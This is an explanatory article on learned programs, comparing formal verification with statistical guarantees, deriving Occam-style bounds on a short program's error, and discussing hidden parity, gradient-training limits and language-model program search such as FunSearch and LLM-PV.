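# Verifying Learned Programs, and What a Program's Shortness Guarantees

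## What is a learned program, and what can be guaranteed about it?

A learned program is source code that was selected because it fits example data. In ordinary software development, a programmer knows the rule and writes it down. For a learned program, the user supplies examples of what the rule should produce, and the code comes from a search, a language model, or a procedure that extracts it from a neural network. The result looks like ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet formula, a few lines of Python, or the controller of a simulated car. But there may be no programmer who can explain why a given line is there, and the examples cover only a small part of the inputs the code will receive.

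Two branches of computer science offer guarantees about learned programs. Statistical learning theory bounds how often a program will be wrong on new inputs. Formal verification gives a machine-checked proof that the program has a stated property on every input it is meant to handle. A program can have either guarantee without the other.

### Where learned programs come from

The best-known way to learn a program is programming by example. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) designed a small language for rearranging text, with conditionals, loops and limited pattern matching, and an algorithm that finds programs in that language from input-output pairs. Microsoft put the idea into Excel as Flash Fill. If a column holds full names and the user types the surname beside the first one, Flash Fill builds a small program that produces the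 typed text from the name, then runs it on the remaining rows. A huge number of programs usually fit a few examples, so, according to Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, the tool uses machine learning to rank the candidates and runs the most likely one.

Learning a program from examples requires some way of ranking the candidate programs. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs that give different outputs on other inputs. The preference for one program over another has to come from outside the data, and may favor short code or code to which a language model assigns a high probability.

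Learned programs also come from control, where a policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Most modern policies are neural networks, but a 2018 method called Neurally Directed Program Search produces source code instead. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works on a car-racing simulator. The method starts from a neural network that can already drive and records its actions in many situations. It then enumerates candidate programs in a small language and tunes the numbers in each so that it imitates the recorded actions. The candidate that drives best becomes the starting point for a further local search. One program in this language adjusts the engine speed towards a setting of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, and towards 0.40 otherwise.

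Since 2023 much of the activity has moved to language models that write candidate programs for an automatic scorer to judge. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a systematic evaluator. Its successor, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), works on whole codebases. Language models propose programs, evaluators run and score them, and a database of scored programs determines which ones go into later prompts. This loop produced a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, which by May 2025 had been in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds cache management and the Spanner database to the list of uses. Brenner (2025), in *An AI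 system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, reports a similar system for science, which found 40 new methods for single-cell data analysis that beat the top human-developed ones on a public leaderboard.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. They take 200 labelled examples and show half of them to a language model, which writes up to five Python programs. They then use the other half to choose which program to keep.

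### Errors on the sample and errors on new inputs

To say how good a learned program is, one has to say on which inputs. The standard terms, as Singhal and colleagues set them out, start from a distribution D, which fixes how likely each possible input is to turn up. A training sample is a set of m inputs drawn independently from D, each with its correct output y(x). For a program h there are then two error rates:

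- The observed error is the share of the sample on which h gives the wrong output.
- The population error is Pr[h(x) ≠ y(x)], the probability that h is wrong on a fresh input x drawn from D.

Running the program gives its observed error. The population error matters to a user, but nobody can compute it directly because nobody has the whole distribution. Unlike simpler predictors, programs can also crash or run forever. Singhal and colleagues impose a time limit and reject any candidate that exceeds it. Chan and Cotterell treat a crash or timeout as a special output, which is scored like any other answer and is usually wrong.

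A small example shows how far these terms reach. Suppose a learner receives non-empty lists of non-negative numbers, each labelled with its maximum: 3, 8, 1 with the label 8, or 0, 0 with the label 0. It returns this program:

```
set m to 0
for each v in the list:
    if v exceeds m, set m to v
return m
```

The observed error and the population error are both zero, because the program is right on every list of the kind it was trained on. Yet on the list −5, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list, and it makes the same mistake on any list of only negative numbers.

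More data of the same kind would not reveal the fault. A second program that starts m at the first number in the list instead of at 0 is correct even when every number is negative, but the two programs always agree on non-empty lists of non-negative numbers. If the lists later hold winter temperatures, each independently as likely to be below zero as above it, then one in 32 lists of five readings is entirely negative. On such lists of five, the first program's population error rises from zero to about 3%.

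### What a proof needs

A proof begins with a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. It usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output.

Schreiner (2014), in *Formal Methods in Software Development*, sets almost exactly the loop above as a university exercise. The precondition is that the array has at least one element and every element under consideration is non-negative. The postcondition is that m is at least as large as every element and equals one of them. Both halves of the postcondition are necessary, because a program that always returned some enormous number would satisfy the first on most arrays anyone is likely to try, and a program that returned the first element would always satisfy the second.

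We can prove the program correct for lists of every length without running it. Before the first pass through the loop, m is 0, and the first number v is at least 0. If v is larger than 0, m becomes v, and if v is 0, m already equals it. After one pass, m is therefore the largest number seen so far. Each later pass keeps this true because m changes to v exactly when v is larger, so m is the largest number in the list when the loop ends.

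The precondition is needed in the first pass. Without it, v could be −5, m would stay at 0, and the claim would fail. Marché's *FoVeOOS'11 Competition* specifies a maximum-finding program whose only precondition is that the array is non-empty. The learned program does not meet that specification, so it cannot be proved correct against it.

### Average case and every input

A typical statistical guarantee is that, with probability at least 99% over the draw of the sample, the population error is at most 2%. The second probability, 2%, allows the program to be wrong on some inputs, without identifying which. The first, 99%, allows for an unlucky sample. For example, if a learner sees ten lists of two different numbers in random order, the program "return the last number" fits all ten with probability 1 in 1,024, although it is wrong half the time. A theorem about learning from random data has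 to allow for such a sample.

The guarantee also depends on D. For the maximum program, it holds over non-negative lists but no longer holds when the inputs are temperatures. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, whatever the distribution, including rare inputs and inputs an adversary might choose.

A proof guarantees only the property it proves. *The 1st Verified Software Competition*, by Klebanov, Müller and colleagues, describes a 2010 contest in which entrants had to compute the sum and maximum of an array of N natural numbers, and prove that the sum is at most N times the maximum. Leino (2010), in *Problem1-SumMax.dfy*, solved the problem in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using the same loop that starts the maximum at 0. Leino's comments note that the proof does not need the assumption that the elements are non-negative, and that the problem did not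 ask for a proof that the returned maximum is the array's maximum.

On the array −5, −2, Leino's loop returns a sum of −7 and a maximum of 0, although the correct maximum is −2. The result still satisfies the property that the sum is at most the array's length times the maximum, because −7 is at most 2 times 0. The property holds for every integer array, including those on which the program gets the maximum wrong.

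Other entrants proved more. The team using KeY, a verifier for Java, also proved that the program returns the true sum and maximum. Rod Chapman, working in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for safety-critical code, proved that the loop terminates and that its arithmetic never overflows, meaning no number grows too large for the machine to store. The whole job took 107 minutes for a program of a few lines. Overflow does not arise in Leino's proof because Dafny's integers have no upper limit. Each of these is a separate property that somebody has to think of before it can be proved.

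If the postcondition fixes the right answer for every input, as Schreiner's does, a proof settles the statistical question, because the population error is then zero under every distribution that stays within the precondition. But many tasks have no such postcondition. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, shows a learned program that detects from tracking data whether two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. People can label the videos, but defining a sniff in logic is much harder, so only a statistical guarantee is available for whether the program detects one correctly.

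### The case for programs over neural networks

Researchers expected learned programs to do better than neural networks on both kinds of guarantee, and the expectation has three parts.

Programs can be short, and the statistical bound on a program's error gets tighter as its description gets shorter. The maximum program takes fewer than a hundred characters, whereas the networks that Singhal and colleagues trained for comparison with their programs have between about 75 million and 1.7 billion adjustable numbers each. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that the search system FunSearch favours highly compact programs. Structure also helps, according to Chaudhuri, because a loop runs on data of any size, so a program that handles lists of five numbers correctly will often handle lists of five thousand.

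Programs are also readable. The mouse classifier amounts to a rule that the animals are sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar, and a biologist can disagree with that rule. A reader who knows that negative numbers may turn up can find the fault in the first line of the maximum program before any test exposes it.

Software engineers have been building verifiers for ordinary code for decades. For deep networks, *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) notes that checking even simple properties is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method explodes in the worst case. By the time of Chaudhuri's later survey, methods for verifying networks had scaled only to fairly small models, while researchers had already proved properties such as stability for some control policies written as programs.

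These hoped-for benefits still need to be tested, and the evidence on accuracy and generalisation is mixed. The mouse classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, slightly below the 0.89 of a neural network on the same task. In the racing simulator, the original experiments seemed to clearly favour programs. Neural policies lapped their training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for the program, but all three crashed on an unfamiliar track that the program completed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program handled new tracks because it drove more slowly, so they halved the reward for speed and trained 30 new networks. Thirteen learned to finish the training track, and about three quarters of those also finished the unfamiliar one.

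That result removes much of the programs' apparent advantage, but not all of it, since more than half of the networks never learned the first track. A second experiment, on a set of grid-world puzzles, also weakens the case for programs. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same sparse observations that the programs receive. After training on small grids, the network got perfect scores on 100-by-100 grids in four of the five tasks, while the program-search system did so in two. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on some tasks, and propose looking at those that require a stack, a last-in-first-out store that neural networks have trouble learning to use.

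## Why should a short program that fits the data be right on new data?

The statistical case for short programs comes from counting. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them would match a large sample by luck. In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) used this idea to prove that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is also an efficient method for learning.

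### Counting the bad programs

A program counts as bad here if its population error is above a chosen rate ε, say 10%. On a random input, a bad program gives the right output with probability at most 1 − ε. If the program was picked before anyone saw the data, and the m examples are independent, the probability that it is right on all of them is at most (1 − ε)^m. At ε = 10%, this bound is about 35% for ten examples and less than 1 in 37,000 for 100.

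A learner, however, searches a huge number of programs and keeps one that fits. With enough candidates, some bad program will fit by luck, so the proof has to limit the probability that any of them does. In a language with alphabet S, there are at most |S|^L programs of length L, because each of the L positions can hold any of |S| symbols. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the union bound. The probability that some bad program of length L fits the whole sample is therefore at most |S|^L × (1 − ε)^m.

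The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, but the chance that any one of them fits the data by luck shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With an alphabet of 64 symbols and ε = 10%, about 40 more examples make up for each extra symbol in the program.

The user usually does not know in advance how long the right program is, so the argument has to cover every length at once. To do this, divide the acceptable probability of failure, δ, among the lengths, and give length L a share of δ/(2L²). Added up over all lengths, these shares come to about 0.82δ, which is within the budget. Since (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−εm), it is enough to choose ε so that |S|^L × e^(−εm) equals δ/(2L²). Taking logarithms and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every program of length L that fits all m examples has

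population error ≤ [L ln|S| + ln(2L²/δ)] / m.

Singhal and colleagues state the bound in this form for a learner that tries programs from shortest to longest and returns the first that fits. If a correct program of length L exists, the learner returns a program no longer than L, so the formula holds with L as the program length. But the derivation covers all programs simultaneously, so the bound applies to any program that fits, whether it came from a search, a language model or a lucky guess.

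The count of |S|^L programs limits the chance of a lucky fit only if the user fixed the alphabet and the meaning of its symbols before seeing the data. Otherwise, the user could add a symbol that stands for a complete table of the right answers, and the table would be a program of length one.

### What the bound comes to in numbers

Suppose the program that finds the maximum of a list by starting m at 0 has 30 tokens in a language with 64 symbols, and the user accepts a 1% chance of an unlucky sample. Then L ln|S| is 30 × 4.159, or 124.8, and ln(2L²/δ) is ln(180,000), or 12.1. The bound is 136.9 divided by the number of examples. The table also gives the bound for a 60-token program.

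| Examples | Bound for 30 tokens | Bound for 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.68 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 13.7% | 26.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 2.6% |

With 200 examples, the bound on the error rate is above 50%, so for a yes-or-no question it guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. The bound falls below 50% at 274 examples and below 5% at about 2,740.

The bound depends much more on the program's length than on the level of confidence required. Doubling the length nearly doubles the bound, whereas cutting the chance of an unlucky sample from 1% to one in a million raises it only from 13.7% to 14.6% at 1,000 examples.

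Each symbol from an alphabet of 64 takes six bits, so the 30-symbol program has a description length of 180 bits. The bound is roughly 0.69 times the description length divided by the number of examples. To be useful, the program has to be much shorter in bits than the list of examples it explains. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, summarise the theorem as "in order to learn, it suffices to compress."

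The bound is an upper limit and can be far above the true error. The maximum program has zero population error on non-negative lists, but the formula still gives 13.7% at 1,000 examples because length is the only property of the program it uses.

### How short is short enough?

Finding the very shortest program that fits is often computationally hard, so Blumer and colleagues asked for less. A textbook chapter that is also called *Occam's Razor* gives the usual form of their condition. Let n be the size of an input and s the length of the shortest correct program. An Occam learner always returns a program that fits the sample, and the length of that program is at most

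(n × s)^α × m^β,

where α and β are constants and β is less than 1. The program may be much longer than necessary, and it may even grow as more examples arrive, provided that it grows more slowly than the number of examples.

Requiring β to be below 1 excludes memorisation. A program can always fit the data by storing every example in a table and answering "no" to everything else. Such a table takes n + 1 bits per example, so its length grows in proportion to m, and nobody would expect it to predict new examples well. With β below 1, the length divided by m shrinks towards zero as m grows, and so does the bound. The closer β is to 1, the slower this happens. The number of examples needed grows with exponent 1/(1 − β), which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9.

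A partial converse also holds. Board and Pitt showed in 1990, as Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, that for many classes of hypothesis, including arbitrary programs, any efficient learner can be turned into an Occam learner. The construction runs the learner on the sample as if the sample were the whole distribution. The resulting program is wrong on only a small share of the sample, and a list of exceptions corrects those cases. The corrected program fits the whole sample, and its length grows more slowly than the sample because the list of exceptions does. In Board and Pitt's version, the allowed length also depended on how much confidence the user demanded, but Keinath-Esmail proved that this dependence is unnecessary.

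Length can overstate how many programs a learner might return. Li and colleagues give the example of DNA sequencing software, which reconstructs a genome of three billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters by repeatedly merging the two that overlap most. An enormous number of strings are as long as its output, but each output consists mostly of long stretches of the true genome, so for any given genome the software could return far fewer of them. Counting only those reduces the number of fragments that suffice by a factor of about seven. The union bound needs to cover only what the learner might return, and length is a convenient way to limit how many possibilities there are. Shortness itself may not be what matters, because a long program can sometimes have the same guarantee.

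### Certifying programs learned from examples

Tools for programming by example often work from two to four examples, far too few for a bound of this kind. Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) asked in *SynGuar* how many examples would be enough.

SynGuar uses a language for rearranging text that contains infinitely many programs, so the language's size cannot simply be put into the formula. Instead, SynGuar takes examples one at a time and, after each, calculates an upper limit on the number of programs that still fit. When that limit is small enough, SynGuar stops counting and draws fresh examples. If N programs remain, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε fresh examples are enough to certify whichever program it returns. The examples have to be fresh because the earlier ones helped select the N programs and cannot also test them independently.

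One SynGuar task was to separate the first four words of a text with commas. About 10^42 programs fitted the first example, about 300,000 fitted the first four, and only 18 fitted the first twelve. For an error below 5% with 98% confidence, the formula then requires (ln 18 + ln 50)/0.05 further examples, which rounds up to 137, for a total of 149. If SynGuar had stopped counting after the first example, it would have needed about 2,000 more examples.

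SynGuar needed 197 examples on average to reach this level on 16 text tasks like those Flash Fill handles. A second version, for programs that can contain conditions, needed 357 on average over 59 tasks from a standard competition. On the text tasks, SynGuar found a fully correct program in 94% of runs, compared with 34% for the same tool with four random examples.

The second version also needs more examples to certify more complex programs. It tries programs with no conditions first, then programs with one, then programs with two, and allots a third of the failure probability to each stage, much as the general proof divides δ among lengths. For one task, 213 examples were enough to certify a program with no conditions. It would have needed around 1,300 to return a program with one condition, and around 2,400 for a program with two.

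These certificates apply only to inputs from the same distribution as the examples. Wang and colleagues generated the inputs at random, in the first set as strings of 8 to 16 letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks, and ran a known correct program to get the outputs. The 5% applies to strings like those, not to a column of real surnames, and few spreadsheet users would type 197 examples to cover surnames. The method suits cases where a machine can supply the outputs, such as replacing an old program that still runs but that nobody can read.

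Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021) used the theory to design a better tool in *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification*. They began with Eusolver, a leading tool for learning programs made of nested if-then-else statements. Eusolver collects short expressions that are each right on some of the examples, then looks for conditions to join them. Ji and colleagues proved by counterexample that it is not an Occam learner. Suppose the correct program is x + 1 and the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to n. The constant 2 is right when x is 1, the constant 3 is right when x is 2, and so on. Eusolver tries these constants before the longer expression x + 1, so it collects one constant per example and never reaches x + 1. The resulting program is a lookup table whose length grows in proportion to the number of examples.

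Ji and colleagues' own tool, PolyGen, limits the number of expressions as well as the size of each. It starts with a low cap and raises it only when it cannot find a set of expressions that covers the examples. It then joins the expressions in a single chain of conditions, with one fewer condition than expressions. They proved that PolyGen satisfies the Occam condition.

In tests on 100 integer arithmetic tasks, PolyGen solved 9.55 times as many tasks as Esolver, a tool that always returns the smallest program that fits, and needed almost the same number of examples. On tasks that PolyGen also solved, Eusolver and its relative Euphony needed 1.12 to 2.42 times as many examples as PolyGen. PolyGen needed 12.2 examples on average to learn a program that returns the largest of three numbers. On the same task, CVC4, a logic solver that can also run on examples, produced a program that was still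 wrong on more than 97% of inputs after 300 examples.

Twelve examples are far fewer than the counting bound would require. The theorem behind PolyGen also contains constants that Ji and colleagues leave unspecified, so unlike SynGuar, it cannot certify a particular program. The Occam condition served as a design rule for PolyGen, and the evidence that the rule works well on so few examples is experimental.

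### When some of the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that a correct program fits the data exactly. Sakakibara points out in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the original results depend strongly on this assumption. A person who labels thousands of video clips will get some wrong, so even the best program will disagree with part of the sample.

The counting argument still works, but the evidence against each bad program is weaker. Without noise, one mistake is enough to reject a program. With noise, the learner has to distinguish a program that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is wrong 12% of the time, and chance variation in the observed error can hide the difference. For a single program, the probability that its population error exceeds its observed error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. Dividing δ among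 the lengths as before gives, for every program of length L,

population error ≤ observed error + √([L ln|S| + ln(2L²/δ)] / (2m)).

Because of the square root, the allowance added to the observed error shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. For the 30-token program, it is 26 percentage points at 1,000 examples and 8.3 at 10,000. Reducing it to 1.4 points takes about 365,000 examples, compared with 10,000 without noise. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Shortest Program Interpolation Learning*, quote a sharper version in which the square-root term shrinks as the best program's error rate falls, so a few bad labels increase the allowance less than these figures suggest.

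The bound also gives a way to choose a program. The learner should add each candidate's observed error to the allowance for its length and take the candidate with the smallest total. A longer program is then chosen over a shorter one only if it reduces the observed error by more than it increases the allowance.

Manoj and Srebro asked what happens if a learner ignores this advice and returns the shortest program that fits every label, including the wrong ones. Suppose a short program gives the true rule and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. The true rule then disagrees with 10% of new labels, and no program can do better. With a noise rate of p, the shortest exact fit's error on new labels tends to 2p(1 − p) as the sample grows, which is 18% here. Since the noise in new labels is independent of the input, the program disagrees with the true rule on 10% of inputs.

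The figure follows from how a short program fits the noise. Imagine a huge family of numbered functions, each of which flips the true rule's answer on a random-looking 10% of all inputs. If the family is large enough, some function in it flips exactly the answers in the sample that need flipping, and the program only has to store that function's number alongside the true rule. The number takes about 0.47 bits per example, however long the inputs are. But the function also flips the rule's answers on 10% of new inputs, where there is no reason to flip them. A program that instead contained the true rule and a list of the mislabeled inputs would do nearly as well as the true rule on new data, because new inputs would rarely be on the list. That program would be longer, though, because the list has to spell out each input in full.

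So the longer program with the list is more accurate than the shorter one. The shorter one is also only theoretical, because Manoj and Srebro specify the family of functions by a search through all possible families, which no computer could finish.

The harm is limited because even noise takes fairly few bits to memorise. In an earlier version of the paper, *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023), Manoj and Srebro prove that for any learning rule that fits the sample exactly, −log₂(1 − expected error) is at most the program's average length in bits divided by m. A program that is right on the sample and often wrong elsewhere carries information about which inputs were in the sample, and its length limits how much information it can carry. With 10% noise, the length per example tends to 0.47 bits, so the limit on the expected error tends to 28%. This limit holds even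 if the noise follows a pattern, while the exact figure of 18% applies when the noise is random. Whenever the best program is wrong less than half the time, the limit is below one half, so a learner that fits all the noise still does better than a coin toss.

### When the inputs change

These bounds apply only to inputs from the distribution that produced the examples, because (1 − ε)^m was derived using a program's error on that distribution.

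The maximum program fits 10,000 lists of non-negative numbers but is wrong on every all-negative list. The theorem's bound of 1.4% still holds, because it covers only lists drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and all-negative lists had probability zero in that distribution.

Preferring shorter programs makes this error more likely. The correct version, which starts m at the first number in the list, also fits the sample, but in many languages it is a few tokens longer. In those languages, a learner that returns the shortest program that fits will choose the faulty version over the correct one, however many non-negative lists it sees.

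A weaker guarantee still holds if the distribution of inputs changes only mildly. If no group of inputs is more than five times as likely in use as it was in the sample's distribution, the error can rise at most fivefold, so a bound of 1.4% becomes 7%. To calculate this, the user has to know how much the distribution may change. No such factor exists if some inputs in use are of a kind that could not occur in training.

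Rare inputs cause a similar problem. If one list in a thousand is entirely negative, a sample of 1,000 lists contains no such list about 37% of the time. The faulty program then fits the sample, and its population error of 0.1% is well below the bound of 13.7%. But it gives a wrong answer every time to someone whose lists are all entirely negative, such as winter temperatures from a very cold place.

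### Prediction without independent examples

One version of the guarantee makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. It applies to a predictor that takes inputs in sequence and, for each one, gives a probability to every possible answer and then receives the right answer. Its loss on each input is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is zero if that probability was 100% and one bit if it was 50%.

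The predictor starts by giving every program a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits. If every program ends with a special marker, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The predictor makes each prediction by a weighted vote of the programs, then discards the programs that were wrong once the answer is known.

The proof starts from the fact that the probability the predictor gives to the whole sequence of right answers equals the share of the original weight left at the end. The true program is never wrong, so its weight is part of what is left. For a true program of 180 bits, this share is at least 2^(−180), so the total loss is at most 180 bits, however long the sequence is and whoever chose the inputs. If the predictor always gives the answer with the most weight, each mistake adds at least one bit to the loss, so it makes at most 180 mistakes,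 even over a billion inputs.

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives this bound for pairs of inputs and labels, and extends it to programs that give probabilities instead of definite answers. In that case, the predictor's expected total loss exceeds the true program's loss by at most the true program's length. The proof does not require the inputs to be independent, so the bound still holds when their distribution changes partway through.

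Solomonoff induction, which predicts using all possible programs, is uncomputable. Bushnaq also gives a version that admits only programs of a fixed length that stay within set limits on time and memory. Its total loss exceeds that of the best such program by at most that program's length. This version is computable in principle, but for 180-bit programs it could mean running 2^180 of them, about 10^54, which is impractical. Even finding one short program that fits the data is hard.

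The bound also limits only the total loss, so much of that loss can fall on a single important input. Suppose that the predictor has processed a million lists of non-negative numbers, and that the faulty and the correct maximum programs have both been right every time. If the correct program is three tokens longer, it takes 18 more bits, and its weight is about 262,000 times smaller. When the first all-negative list arrives, the predictor therefore gives the wrong answer, 0, with near certainty. It loses about 18 bits, which is well within the bound.

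The predictor then learns the right answer, discards the faulty program and gets the next all-negative list right. A learned program in ordinary use gets no such correction, so it keeps returning 0 for all-negative lists until someone notices.

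## Can a short program be found without trying them all?

The bound for short programs applies to any program that fits the data, but it does not help find one. Enumeration, which tries programs from shortest to longest, could take about 10^54 trials to reach a 30-token program in a language of 64 symbols. Singhal and colleagues count about 10^21 candidates even for programs of ten keyboard characters. Drawing programs at random is no faster, because in a language of |S| symbols each draw produces a given program of length L with probability |S|^(−L).

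Training a neural network by gradient avoids this search. It starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly shifts them slightly in the direction that reduces the average error on a batch of examples. The gradient, which is the rate at which that error would change with each weight, gives the direction. Each step takes little computation. But for some sets of rules that each fit in one line of code, the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is correct, so training can need an enormous number of examples.

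### Hidden parity

The standard example is hidden parity. Each input is a string of n random bits. Somebody has secretly chosen k of the n positions, and the label is "even" or "odd" depending on the number of 1s in those positions. With 100 bits and ten hidden positions, there are about 17 trillion choices.

Very few examples are enough to identify the right choice. A wrong choice agrees with the label on exactly half of all inputs, so it fits m random examples with probability 2^(−m). With 51 examples, the chance that at least one of the 17 trillion wrong choices fits is below 1%. A learner with unlimited time could test every choice on those 51 examples and keep the one that fits.

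A learner with limited time has a problem, because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than an entirely wrong one. Suppose the hidden positions are 1 and 2, and the learner guesses 1 and 3. The guess agrees with the label exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which happens half the time. A guess with no correct position also agrees with it half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the accuracy of a guess therefore gives no feedback about which positions are correct until all of them are.

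### Why averages reveal so little

The case against gradient training applies to any learner that uses data only through averages. In Kearns's statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. A gradient over a large batch is roughly an average of this kind, and the tolerance accounts for rounding and sampling error.

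For hidden parity, we can work out how many candidates one such question can rule out:

1. Write the label as +1 for even and −1 for odd. Any question is then the sum of a term that ignores the label and a term that multiplies the label by some function b of the input. Only the average of the term with the label depends on the hidden positions, and it equals the correlation between b and the true parity.
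2. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1.
3. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with b larger than τ. If the true parity is any of the others, the learner may get the same answer as if the labels were coin tosses.
4. Each question rules out at most 1/τ² candidates in this way, so a learner facing N candidates needs about N × τ² questions.

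At a tolerance of 0.001, each question rules out at most a million of the 17 trillion candidates, so the learner needs about 17 million questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, for parities of any size on n bits, a learner must either ask exponentially many questions or get exponentially precise answers.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) applies the same idea directly to the gradient. At any fixed setting of the weights, the gradient's variance across the possible target parities is at most G²/N, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights and N is the number of parities. For 30 bits, N is about a billion. The bound holds for every architecture, however large the network. In the paper's experiment, a network that could represent every parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

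Singhal and colleagues turn the argument into a minimum number of examples. They model training as a procedure that updates one weight at a time and sees each fresh example only through a gradient value rounded to b bits. To reach an error of 25% or less, with probability at least 5/6 for every choice of hidden positions, the procedure needs at least a constant times

√N / 2^b

examples. For ten positions out of 100, √N is about 4.2 million.

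Dividing by 2^b weakens this considerably. Ignoring the unspecified constant, 4.2 million falls to about 16,000 with 8-bit gradients and to 63 with 16-bit gradients. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with 16-bit numbers, so the formula alone does not explain why such training fails.

The precision of the gradients also affects what training can learn. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved that if gradients are precise enough for the batch size, gradient training can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples. Their proof uses a network with the other algorithm's computation built into it. They also proved that with coarse gradients and large batches, training can do no more than statistical queries can.

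Ordinary training can also learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on up to 30 bits with up to four hidden positions. For some learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for most of the run and then rose abruptly. With n bits and k hidden positions, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, so training soon becomes impractical as k increases.

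The problem is much easier when the training data include the intermediate steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from such data, and can then learn to answer without the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for deeper transformers. But whoever writes out the steps must already know the hidden positions, so this method can only teach a rule that someone already knows.

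### A shortcut for parity, and its limits

Ordinary algebra can solve parity quickly. For each position, let an unknown be 1 if the position is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each example gives one linear equation in these unknowns, with arithmetic modulo 2. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, then solves the system. This takes more examples than testing every choice. According to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, the solution may contain far more than k positions, so the guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to n.

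Wrong labels ruin the method because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows that if each label is wrong with probability 25%, the sum of s labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1). For ten labels this is already 49.95%. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that the best known algorithm for noisy parity on d bits takes 2^O(d/log d) steps, which is only slightly better than exponential.

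No fast method can work for every short program if secure cryptography exists. Abbe and colleagues cite a known result that, under mild cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can learn every function that a fast program computes. A cipher with a secret key is a short program, and its output looks random to anyone without the key. Any practical method will therefore fail on some short programs, and its users can only hope that they don't need those.

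### Letting a language model propose

LLM-PV, a method from Singhal and colleagues, uses a pretrained language model to choose which programs to try. Given the training half of the examples, the model proposes up to k programs, and LLM-PV selects the one with the fewest errors on the validation half. It never feeds the validation results back to the model.

The number of proposals needed depends on the proposal mass p, the probability that a single proposal has a population error of at most a target ε. The probability that none of k proposals meets the target is (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, then 368 proposals give a 97.5% chance that at least one does.

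With the five proposals that Singhal and colleagues allowed, the model must propose a good program at least 52% of the time (p ≥ 0.52) to have the same chance.

They tested LLM-PV on 13 yes-or-no tasks:

- four parities, over all the bits, the first half, three random positions or ten random positions
- two searches for a fixed pattern of bits
- recognising palindromes
- recognising balanced brackets of two types
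- testing whether a 100-digit number is prime
- testing whether it is prime after 47 has been added
- the parity of a string after one step of a cellular automaton, a rule that updates each bit from its neighbours
- deciding whether a graph has many separate components
- the parity of a SHA-256 hash, a cryptographic scrambling of the input

Each task came with 200 labelled examples, split in half, and the main inputs had length 100. Singhal and colleagues measured accuracy on 10,000 further cases, half of them positive.

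The best model was OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking with tools, which let it run code while working on a proposal. It reached 100% accuracy on ten of the 13 tasks. The table compares its accuracy on six of them with that of the same model without tools, the same model asked for labels instead of a program, and the best of several transformers that Singhal and colleagues trained or fine-tuned on the 200 examples.

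| Task | Programs, with tools | Programs, no tools | Labels, with tools | Best trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-position parity | 100% | 50.4% | 79% | 51.3% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 79.9% | 59% | 52.7% |
| Primality | 100% | 52.9% | 62% | 58.9% |
| Primality after adding 47 | 80.6% | 64.0% | 56% | 60.3% |
| Graph components | 96.9% | 51.0% | 51% | 65.7% |
| SHA-256 parity | 50.1% | 50.2% | 46% | 51.2% |

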